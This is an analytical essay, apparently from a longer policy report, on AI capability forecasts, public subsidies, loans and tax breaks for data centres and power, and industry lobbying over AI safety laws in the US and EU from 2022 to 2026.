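Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the best-known case for expecting slow change. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that inventors can find a new method quickly, but firms need time to turn it into products, and other organisations need much longer to change how they work. Their account predicts the gap between code and releases. Their companion guide, published in September 2025, kept the argument and explained that "normal" did not mean minor. They want governments to make society more resilient to failures and misuse, and are wary of measures that confine powerful AI to a few companies.

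AI research itself fits their account less well. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

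Some readers concluded that governments are badly underrating AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thinks AI may be able to run its own research within a year. Tom Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks the finding refutes economists who expected a shortage of computing power to prevent any such speed-up, but that a shortage could still slow progress later.

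Both views could be right for several years. An AI laboratory can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, while a hospital has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and replace old software. Safety rules have to keep up with the laboratories, but the returns on subsidised data centres depend largely on customers like the hospital.

Claims without a date or a measure are the hardest to check. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to Mapping Ignorance's rebuttal, *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026). The word refers to the point at which machines improve themselves too fast for humans to follow or predict. Altman gave no measure that could show whether he was wrong, so the remark is a good example of what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "deep hype".

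### The difference from cellulosic fuel

Official forecasts for cellulosic fuel's first years were all far too high. AI forecasters have erred in both directions, and since 2025 the most damaging errors about capability have been underestimates, as they were with solar power. The evidence about AI is also better, because outsiders can test a public model soon after its release, whereas the EPA had to take Cello Energy's word for its factory. Outsiders have less evidence for judging claims about a company's internal research.

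AI resembles cellulosic fuel more closely on finances than on whether the technology works. For cellulosic fuel, Congress had better evidence about the supply of plant matter than about the price of the fuel. AI models clearly work, but the forecasts that customers will pay enough to cover the data centres come mostly from companies that build the centres or sell what runs in them. An official who dismissed capability forecasts as hype would have been badly unprepared for 2026, but lending money on the revenue forecasts would mean relying on the borrower's own sales projections, as the Department of Energy did with Solyndra.

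## Public money and favours for the AI build-out, 2022 to 2026

American officials have paid chipmakers, forgiven sales tax on servers, lent to electricity companies that expect to supply data centres, and relaxed rules on bonds and building permits, but they have mostly avoided lending to AI companies directly. Taxpayers are therefore less exposed to errors in OpenAI's revenue forecasts than to errors in forecasts of how much electricity data centres will need. If the electricity forecasts are too high, households will pay much of the cost through their bills, where it is harder to see than a failed loan.

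### Chips, shares and tax breaks

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the American semiconductor industry, including $39 billion for factories. It also gave companies a tax credit worth 25% of their investment in chip factories. Congress passed the act more than three months before ChatGPT appeared, though it now looks like AI policy. Its supporters pointed to a chip shortage that had stopped car factories in 2021 and to the country's dependence on Taiwan for the most advanced chips. Both problems already existed, so hype had little to do with the act.

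The largest award, $7.86 billion, went to Intel, which had promised to start production at a new site in Ohio in 2025. Intel later postponed the opening to 2030 or after. It lost $18.8 billion in 2024, having missed most of the market for AI chips. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned $8.9 billion of unpaid awards into 433 million Intel shares, about a tenth of the company. In return, the government gave up its right to reclaim money or share in the profits of the subsidised projects.

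Unlike the loan to Tesla, shares let the government gain if the company does well. Intel's share price rose by more than half between the deal and the end of 2025. But the government now owns part of a company whose competitors it taxes and regulates. *When Uncle Sam Turns Venture Capitalist, What Could Go Wrong?* (Varney, 2026) quotes the finance professor Steven Kaplan, who says government investment "generally doesn't work" because officials lack the best information, face political pressure and earn nothing for choosing well. Its main example is Ascend Elements, a battery recycler that went bankrupt in April 2026 and cost taxpayers nearly $320 million in grants.

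More than 30 US states exempt servers and other data-centre equipment from sales tax. Legislators passed many of these exemptions when data centres were much smaller, and few set a cap, so the cost grew without another vote as operators bought far more expensive AI servers. Virginia gave up about $928 million in revenue in its 2023 fiscal year. Texas raised its estimate of one year's cost from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years, according to Good Jobs First, a group critical of corporate subsidies.

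Suppose a company installs $10 billion of servers in a state that exempts them from its 6% sales tax. The exemption costs the state $600 million, or $4 million per job if the site has 150 permanent staff. The state forgives the tax again when the company replaces the servers about five years later.

Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by exempted companies would have gone elsewhere without the tax break. That justifies the exemption reasonably well for Virginia but poorly for the country, since most of the data centres would have opened in another state. Like Spain's 25-year solar price, an uncapped exemption commits a government to an open-ended cost on the assumption that growth will be slow.

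A July 2025 federal law lets all companies deduct the full cost of equipment from taxable profit in the first year, and AI companies buy a great deal of equipment. On $1 billion of servers, at the 21% corporate rate, a company saves $210 million of tax at once, instead of $42 million a year for five years. The total is the same, so the tax break works like an interest-free loan, worth about $19 million at an interest rate of 5%.

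### The 2025 argument over a backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the company's borrowing, in effect a loan guarantee. OpenAI planned to spend $1.4 trillion over eight to ten years, when its revenue was at most $20 billion a year (MacCarthy 2025, *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts*). Spread over ten years, that is $140 billion a year, at least seven times its annual revenue.

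Friar withdrew the word within hours, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Sam Altman denied that OpenAI needed or wanted one, saying, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail."

OpenAI had nevertheless written to the White House the week before, seeking to have Congress extend the tax credit for chip factories to data centres, servers and grid equipment. The July 2025 law had raised that credit to 35%. Unlike a guarantee, a 35% credit on a $10 billion data centre would cost taxpayers $3.5 billion even if the project were highly profitable.

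Few people now publicly defend a bailout of AI companies. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, warned Democrats not to repeat the bank rescues that, in their view, hobbled the Obama administration. In October 2026, House progressives urged Congress to reject AI bailouts, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* (2026). House Democrats also introduced a bill to ban them. Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, told Republicans to embrace the idea of a ban.

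A ban may not hold in a crisis, because Congress can repeal it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the largest AI companies are becoming too big to fail. By early 2025 seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, partly because of AI. If their shares fell sharply, pension savers would lose money too, and politicians would be under pressure to help. Lenders who expect a rescue may already charge AI companies too little interest for the risk, though the size of this effect is hard to measure.

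### The energy loan office turns to AI

The Department of Energy's loan office, which once lent to Solyndra and Tesla, became the main source of federal credit for the build-out. It had more than $289 billion left to lend in 2026. It now lends "almost exclusively" for steady power generation, transmission and nuclear projects, according to Power Magazine's *World's Largest Energy Lender Steers Federal Financing Toward Baseload, Transmission, and Nuclear*.

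In February 2026 the office closed its largest loan ever, $26.5 billion for two Southern Company subsidiaries. Georgia Power gets $22.4 billion and Alabama Power just over $4 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOE gives $26.5 billion loan, largest ever, for energy projects* (2026). The money will support hundreds of projects over eight years, including 5 gigawatts of new gas plants, 6 gigawatts of nuclear upgrades and licence renewals, 3.5 gigawatts of batteries and more than 1,300 miles of transmission and grid work.

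The government is both lender and guarantor, as it was for Solyndra. Latitude Media reports that the Department of Energy estimates the arrangement will save more than $300 million a year in interest. That is about 1.1 percentage points on $26.5 billion. The department expects customers to save more than $7 billion in total.

AI demand is part of the justification for the deal, but the deal did not start with it. A former loan official told Latitude Media that Southern had applied under the Biden administration for about $20 billion, which included solar projects and a lot of transmission. After the 2024 election the company asked the office to put the application "on ice", then changed it to suit the new administration, dropping the solar and adding 5 gigawatts of gas. The official said it hardly mattered what the loan paid for, since its real effect was to lower the utility's overall interest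 costs. Southern did not comment.

Southern could have borrowed the money from banks and bondholders at a higher interest rate. The loan therefore looks mainly like a discount for electricity customers in two states, and only partly like a bet on AI. It was announced in an election year when power bills were a leading complaint.

The loan to AEP Texas, which owns power lines, follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. It closed in July 2026 at up to $3.26 billion and will pay for about 100 transmission projects covering roughly 2,800 miles. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes Loan to AEP Texas* (2026) lists data centres first among the sources of growing demand, ahead of advanced manufacturing and the oil and gas fields of west Texas. The department expects more than a million households and businesses to save a total of about $685 million over 30 years. That is at most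 $23 a year per customer, on a loan of around $3,000 per customer.

The third commitment carries more risk. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) offered $17.5 billion, in up to five loans, for parts that take years to make, such as a nuclear reactor's largest components. The parts are for ten Westinghouse AP1000 reactors, and each loan would cover two of them. Before a project can draw on its loan, Westinghouse and a partner utility must each put in $500 million. With $1 billion of their own money and a $3.5 billion loan, the owners would carry about 22% of the cost of the parts.

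The offer is conditional on the borrowers meeting technical, legal and financial terms. Westinghouse had letters of intent from seven possible partners, which do not oblige them to build. The department thinks ordering parts early could shorten construction by up to three years. If a utility then decides against its reactors, the parts are worth something only to another buyer who wants the same design.

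That went badly in South Carolina, where two utilities abandoned a pair of AP1000 reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Westinghouse had gone bankrupt that March, largely because of cost overruns on this project and on the Vogtle reactors in Georgia. By then, customers of the larger utility were paying about $27 a month for the reactors, which never produced electricity. A settlement cut the charge but left them with more than $2 billion to pay over 20 years.

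### How much electricity will data centres need?

American data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. A terawatt-hour, or a billion kilowatt-hours, is roughly what 95,000 American homes use in a year. Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 of how much electricity data centres would need a few years later differed widely. The table compares those by the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the IEA and McKinsey.

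| Forecaster | Published | For the year | US data-centre demand, terawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | May 2024 | 2030 | 196 to 404 |
| McKinsey | 2024 | 2030 | about 600 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | December 2024 | 2028 | 325 to 580 |
| IEA | April 2025 | 2030 | about 430 |

The highest forecast of data-centre electricity demand in 2030 is three times the lowest. The gap of about 400 terawatt-hours equals the output of some 46 large reactors running all year. In 2024 Goldman Sachs forecast that demand would grow 160% by 2030. The AI Now Institute, though otherwise sceptical of the industry's claims, repeated that figure as evidence of the strain on the grid.

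EPRI's low case already looks too low, because the IEA estimated that American data centres used about 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, and construction has sped up since. Forecasters who were cautious about AI's abilities were mostly wrong, and those who were cautious about its electricity use may be wrong too. The popular electricity forecast of 1999 was too high, but that was because it relied on a bad count of existing computers, and today's counts are much better. It is now uncertain how many planned sites will open and how much more efficient chips will become.

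Utilities plan from their own lists of customers who have asked for power, and those lists are less reliable than the forecasts. MacCarthy describes "phantom data centers", which appear when a company applies to several utilities for a single project. A developer who wants one 1-gigawatt site and applies in four states adds 4 gigawatts to the national total, 3 more than it needs. Southern Company's list of possible large customers came to 75 gigawatts, while all the data centres in the country drew an average of about 20 gigawatts in 2023.

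In July 2025 Ohio's regulators approved a rule that in effect tested how many data centres' requests for power were serious. Under the rule, a new large data centre served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power it requests, every month for 12 years, even if it uses less. The requests on AEP Ohio's list then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. The fall shows that a list of free requests is a poor basis for building power plants. It does not prove that more than half of the requests were empty, because some of the developers who left may have had real projects and found better terms elsewhere.

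A regulated utility also has less reason than most companies to distrust a high demand forecast. Regulators let it charge customers for the plants it builds, plus a profit on the money invested, so its earnings grow when it builds more. A state regulator therefore has to judge a forecast that comes largely from a company that gains if the forecast is believed, as the EPA did with Cello Energy's wood diesel.

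### Who pays if the demand never comes

When a utility builds a plant for a data centre that never opens, or closes early, the data centre's owner pays whatever its contract requires. The utility's other customers pay the rest if the state regulator lets the cost stay in electricity prices, as it usually does when it approved the plant in advance. If the regulator refuses, the utility's shareholders pay. Federal taxpayers pay only if the utility defaults on a federally guaranteed loan, which large regulated utilities very rarely do.

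A federal guarantee for a utility is therefore much safer for taxpayers than the Solyndra guarantee was, mainly because households would bear any losses first.

Take a utility that spends $2.5 billion on a gas plant of 1 gigawatt and recovers the money in equal payments over 30 years, with a return of 7% on whatever is still outstanding. The yearly payment is:

A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

P is the cost of the plant, r is the rate of return and n is the number of years. With P at $2.5 billion, r at 0.07 and n at 30, A is about $201 million. Suppose the utility has 2.5 million households and they carry half of its costs, while businesses carry the other half. If the plant earns nothing, each household pays:

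$201 million × 0.5 ÷ 2.5 million = about $40 a year

Over 30 years that is about $1,200. Five such plants would cost each household about $200 a year.

These figures are illustrative and could be lower. If the utility recovered 40% of the cost by using the plant to replace an old one or selling its power to neighbours, the charge would fall to $24. A cheap federal loan that lowered the average return from 7% to 6% would help much less. It would reduce the yearly payment to $182 million and each household's charge by $4, to about $36.

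The length of the data centre's contract matters more. In Louisiana, regulators allowed the utility Entergy to build gas plants that would supply a Meta data centre with up to 2.2 gigawatts. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, but such plants usually run for 30 or more. In the example, a contract that covered the full cost for 15 years would halve what households could lose, to $600, and they would start paying only in year 16.

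A real estimate from Georgia is similar in size. In late 2025 staff at the state's utility regulator warned that Georgia Power's planned expansion of almost 10 gigawatts, mostly for data centres, could add $20 a month or more to household bills. The company answered that revenue from data centres would push bills down. Regulators had already frozen Georgia Power's basic rates through 2028 and Alabama Power's through 2027, which delays the charge for new plants but does not cancel it.

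MacCarthy proposes that regulators put data centres in their own price class, charge them a non-refundable connection fee, and require a bond or a guaranteed minimum payment. He argued for this in November 2025 because he thought AI models were "probably about as good as they are going to get". That was a bad forecast, but his proposals do not depend on it. A developer who is sure of its demand loses little by guaranteeing payment, so a refusal gives the regulator reason to doubt that demand.

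### Overt and covert bailouts

After the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, the law professor Cheryl Block divided bailouts into overt and covert ones. In an overt bailout, the government openly gives a failing company cash or guarantees its debts. In a covert one, it helps through looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competitors, so the public hardly notices who benefits. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026), a hostile essay in The Nation, applies the covert category to the AI policies of 2026.

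A data-centre owner can raise money by selling bonds that pay investors from the building's rent. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required companies that put together asset-backed securities (bonds backed by a pool of loans or similar assets) to keep some of the risk, normally 5%. A company that can sell all the risk has less reason to care whether the loans are good.

On 23 July 2026 the law firm Latham & Watkins asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, whether this rule covered data-centre bonds. Six days later the SEC's staff agreed that it did not, and the press reported the decision in August. *Data centre securitisation* (Stan, 2026) explains that the legal definition covers assets that turn into cash within a limited time, as a mortgage does when the borrower repays it. The issuer of data-centre bonds still owns the data centre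 after the bonds are repaid. The exemption also lifts some disclosure duties. It applies only where the issuer owns the data centre itself, not to bonds backed by mortgages (Dechert, *SEC Staff Grants No Action Relief to Direct Issuance Data Center*, 2026).

The legal argument is coherent. Latham & Watkins, which had advised on nearly all of these deals since 2018, says in *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* (2026) that companies had been following the rules voluntarily because nobody knew whether they applied. But the rule was meant to stop companies from selling risks they would not hold, and that danger is the same whether or not the building outlasts the bonds.

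So far the amounts are small. Companies sold $15.5 billion of these bonds in 2025, up from $2.4 billion in 2020, according to Almazora (2026), in *SEC exemption clears path for more data-center asset-backed bonds*. A 5% requirement would have made issuers keep about $775 million of the risk on the 2025 bonds, in a year when four technology companies invested around $400 billion. The exemption could matter more in future. In August Nvidia and six financial firms announced plans to raise more than $500 billion for AI computing. The SEC staff's reasoning would apply poorly to bonds backed mainly by chips, since chips lose their value within years. The staff letter has no legal force, so a later commission could take another view.

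Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also object to a White House request of 12 November that federal agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. The White House presented it as an update to ageing rules that would encourage companies to disclose break-ins. The two critics think it protects AI developers from paying for damage from attacks like the one on Hugging Face in July. Both may be true, but the companies that do the most harm would benefit most from a limit on liability.

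"Subsidy" is still a more accurate word than "bailout" for most of this. Block was writing about businesses in distress, while these tax breaks and relaxed rules benefit a thriving industry. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer write that investors began to flee AI stocks in November 2026, but Anthropic's stock market debut that month was still the largest on record. The critics' stronger point is that a favour granted in a boom will still be in force in a slump.

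### The permitting act of December 2026

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer wrote their essay against the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which they call the industry's "crowning bid" for protection. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the bill in September 2026. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December (Groetzinger 2026, *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands*). President Trump signed it on 3 December. The text the House voted on, Senate amendment 6883 to H.R. 2347, fills 50 pages of the Congressional Record for 10 November, according to *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a guide by More Than Just Parks, which opposes the bill.

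The act makes it easier to build power lines, pipelines, mines and power plants. Opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue instead of five years, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). More Than Just Parks, which campaigns for public lands, says that a court can no longer stop a project even if it finds that the approval broke the environmental review law, and that later administrations can almost never withdraw a permit.

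The act also requires federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, and utilities must report their sales to these centres separately (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). States can use the money to lower other customers' bills.

Supporters rely on two estimates. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, calculate that data centres would pay $55 billion towards transmission over the next decade, $35 billion more than without BAAJA. The extra money would be worth about $27 a year to each American household if households received all of it. King, Bower and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, project that household electricity bills would be $50 to $78 a year lower in 2040. They modelled the September version of BAAJA, and they attribute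 part of the saving to cheaper power plants that could connect to the grid sooner. They also expect between 17 and 249 gigawatts of extra clean energy by 2040, a range too wide to show much more than an increase.

An unusual coalition of labour unions and clean-energy companies backed the bill, while environmental and tribal groups fought it, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill* (2026). The climate movement was divided, and the climate group Evergreen Action defended the bill in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026). AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) called it a "backdoor bailout" that overrode local, state and tribal powers in return for "token ratepayer protections". Sarah Bloom Raskin, a former deputy Treasury secretary, agreed in *Comments from the Editors* (2026)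 and complained that Congress was rushing the bill through before the members elected in November could take their seats.

The $35 billion is a substantial sum, so the protections are not worthless, but some of the money would have come anyway. In September the House passed a narrower bill on data-centre costs, which analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said would "largely reinforce" rules that states were already adopting (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Charges for electricity and grid upgrades also work best if the data centre opens. To cover the risk that it never does, a utility needs guaranteed payments like those in Ohio, and the act leaves much of that to the states.

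A follow-up bill, S. 5848, may weaken the protection further. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote on the day Trump signed the act. It would spare data centres that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications or related services from paying for grid upgrades. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the environmental law group Earthjustice thinks the wording might also cover cloud computing and AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude, though the group says the effect is uncertain. If that reading is right, much of the $35 billion would disappear. The House was due to vote on the bill in the second week of December, when it would need a two-thirds majority to pass.

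Forecasts of AI's growth helped to sell the act, but the case for faster permits predates them. Renewable projects were already waiting almost five years for a grid connection in 2023, and most of that queue had nothing to do with AI. The administration's forecast that the act will unlock $1.5 trillion of energy investment deserves more suspicion. Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, notes that Trump and the Democrats who voted for the act disagree about what to invest in, since Senator Sheldon Whitehouse wanted more renewable energy and Trump has shown little interest in it.

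### Europe's AI Continent plan

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published its AI Continent plan in April 2025. The Commission aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The plan sets aside €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. That money is part of a hoped-for €200 billion of public and private investment.

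Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two AI researchers in Ireland, argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the plan rests on speculation by American technology executives. They quote its statement that the next generation of models should "unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence", and say the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated similar claims without evidence. More than 200 scientists and scholars signed a letter asking her to retract them. Shrishak and Birhane also note that data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and that the country was not on course to meet its 2030 emissions target.

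They are right that officials should not adopt a forecast from people who profit from it, but the forecast has been more accurate than they expected. The models of 2026 were a large advance, though people still disagree about whether to call them general intelligence. The Commission's claim may still have been hype if the Commission had little evidence for it in 2025.

The plan's weaker assumption is that better models justify building gigafactories in Europe. European companies can rent computing power from American firms, and a gigafactory pays off only if enough European developers want to train large models there. Even so, the security argument that Europe should not depend on foreign suppliers may justify some public money. This argument, which Congress also made about Taiwan in 2022, depends much less on what AI will be able to do.

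### Is AI like the green transition?

In their June 2026 essay *The AI Revolution Mirrors the Green Transition*, the climate economists Adam Michael Bauer and Gernot Wagner think governments should treat AI and clean energy in similar ways. They point out that both need trillions of dollars at the start and promise gains later. Both also threaten jobs, with AI threatening office work and clean energy threatening fossil-fuel work. The United States dominates AI chips and China dominates solar panels and batteries, and each subsidises its own industry to catch up where the other leads. Bauer and Wagner want governments to retrain workers, share the gains with the places that host data centres or wind farms, and reform permits.

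The comparison with energy works well for workers, local opposition and permits, but less well for subsidies. A household that buys a solar panel cuts emissions for everyone but is not paid for that, so without public help people buy too few panels. Germany's early subsidy also helped make panels cheaper for the rest of the world. AI companies already have paying customers and eager investors, and most of the benefit of a better model goes to the people who sell it and use it. Some AI research, such as work on medicine or model safety, has wide public value that companies cannot charge for. A subsidy for that research would be easier to defend than a tax exemption for every server.

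AI companies cannot easily buy permission to build a power line across several states. Governments can grant it without relying on any forecast, provided the companies pay for the line and keep paying if their plans change.

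## Who shaped the AI safety rules, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have lobbied over safety laws as well as over subsidies and permits. Some critics say the leading laboratories want strict rules because newcomers could not afford to follow them. Others say the companies want weak rules, or a federal law that stops the states from making their own. The record from 2023 to 2026 fits the second criticism better. Lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany softened their rules after companies objected. Neither the United States nor the EU passed a law requiring a licence to build powerful models, which was the proposal most likely to keep newcomers out.

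### Two accounts of capture

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. Safety campaigners, many of whom it considers sincere, are the Baptists, and the large developers are the bootleggers. It cites competition as evidence of the developers' motive. The lead in AI has passed among five or six companies, another ten are close behind, and the price of AI models, adjusted for quality, has fallen by about 80% since 2023. R Street argues that companies under such pressure may seek government protection. Officials who don't understand the models must rely on the companies' experts, who can define terms so that the costs fall on others.

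The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI has many of the features that make regulatory capture easy, and that safety rules might therefore do more harm than good. The law professor Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that laws written for one technology tend to entrench companies already in the market. He would rather let courts apply existing rules on fraud and injury. In October 2025 David Sacks of the White House accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

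Academic critics of the industry give the opposite account. According to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), companies and friendly governments work together against regulation. The companies lobby, hire former officials, give money to parties and repeatedly claim that rules stifle innovation. They also stretch existing laws on copyright, privacy and competition.

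The two accounts predict different behaviour. If the leading companies wanted a barrier, they would back expensive rules and resist exemptions for small developers. If they wanted weak rules, they would oppose expensive ones, look for loopholes and ask Congress to override the states. R Street's figures on competition show why a company might want protection, but they do not show that any company has sought it.

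### Licensing, 2023

The best evidence for the view that AI companies sought regulation to keep out competitors dates from May 2023. Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Microsoft endorsed licensing the same month. IBM, whose executive testified beside Altman, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for risky uses of AI. Google preferred to rely on existing regulators. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the investor Marc Andreessen accused the supporters of licensing of trying to shut out competitors.

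They had a point about licences. An agency that can refuse or delay a model can do the most damage to a start-up, which has to keep paying its staff from investors' money while it waits, whereas a company with millions of customers can go on selling its previous model.

But OpenAI was also lobbying for lighter rules. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had urged EU officials not to class its general-purpose models as high-risk. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing plan that September, but Congress never voted on it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 only required developers to tell the government about the largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous".

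OpenAI's change of mind doesn't fit R Street's theory well. OpenAI had far more competition in 2025 than in 2023, so by that theory it should have wanted a barrier to entry more. It more likely changed its mind because the new administration disliked regulation and a licensing scheme had no chance of passing.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models too. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed that those developers follow codes of conduct instead.

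One of the companies behind the objection was Mistral, a French start-up founded that year. It had the help of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who was involved in founding it. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed independently raised his case. Their European interviewees also described companies trying to widen the act's exemption for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

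The final deal on the EU's AI Act, reached in December 2023, kept binding duties but made them lighter. All developers of general-purpose models must publish some information about them. Only developers of the most powerful models, which the act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. The act left the details to a code of practice.

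Independent experts drafted the code with about a thousand participants and published it in July 2025. Signing it is one way to show compliance. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a written safety framework that meets set criteria, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

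That same month the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act's main duties. In November the Commission proposed to delay the rules on high-risk uses. Developers below the threshold and large laboratories that could adapt their existing safety frameworks gained most.

### California's veto and its narrower law

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, hire an independent auditor every year and report incidents within 72 hours. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the penalties would have been up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

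OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill. OpenAI said Congress should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, including an end to the state's power to sue before any harm had happened, and the legislature made several of them. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Both houses passed it easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

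SB 1047 offered the largest companies a barrier against start-ups, but most of them fought it. Andreessen Horowitz answered that start-ups would suffer anyway, because the threat of lawsuits would make companies like Meta stop giving away the models that start-ups build on. That is a reasonable argument against the bill, but it gives Meta no reason to have wanted the bill, since Meta would be harmed too.

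Newsom then appointed a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that the state concentrate on transparency. Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to follow that advice. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it also protects employees who report safety violations and includes a plan for a public computing cloud for researchers. Compared with SB 1047, the law drops the audits, allows 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most incidents, and caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

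Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to count companies as compliant if they signed the EU code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. Trade groups opposed the bill, but Newsom signed it on 29 September.

Campaigners for stronger rules were disappointed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could publish a framework saying that the company does almost nothing because it thinks the risks are unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework, and the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether it keeps its commitments.

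### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher law in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that it also covered some smaller models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. The maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

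Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups campaigned against New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it in December 2025, and the final text is nearly the same as California's SB 53. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares American state laws with Chinese policy, puts the maximum fine at $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

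The change in who counts as a large developer is better evidence about capture than the change in fines. The final law replaced a threshold of $100 million in computing spending with one of $500 million in annual revenue, and exempted universities' academic research (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). A start-up can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without a product. The original law could have imposed its full duties on such a company, but the revenue threshold exempts it from most of them. An established company that wanted to burden well-funded newcomers would therefore have preferred the original.

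### The campaign to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed the ten-year ban as too blunt. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republican leaders looked for another bill to carry similar language in autumn 2025. They failed again.

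On 11 December 2025 President Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a team to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome, and agencies to consider withholding some federal money from those states. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. The order could still influence legislators who feared a lawsuit or losing broadband funds.

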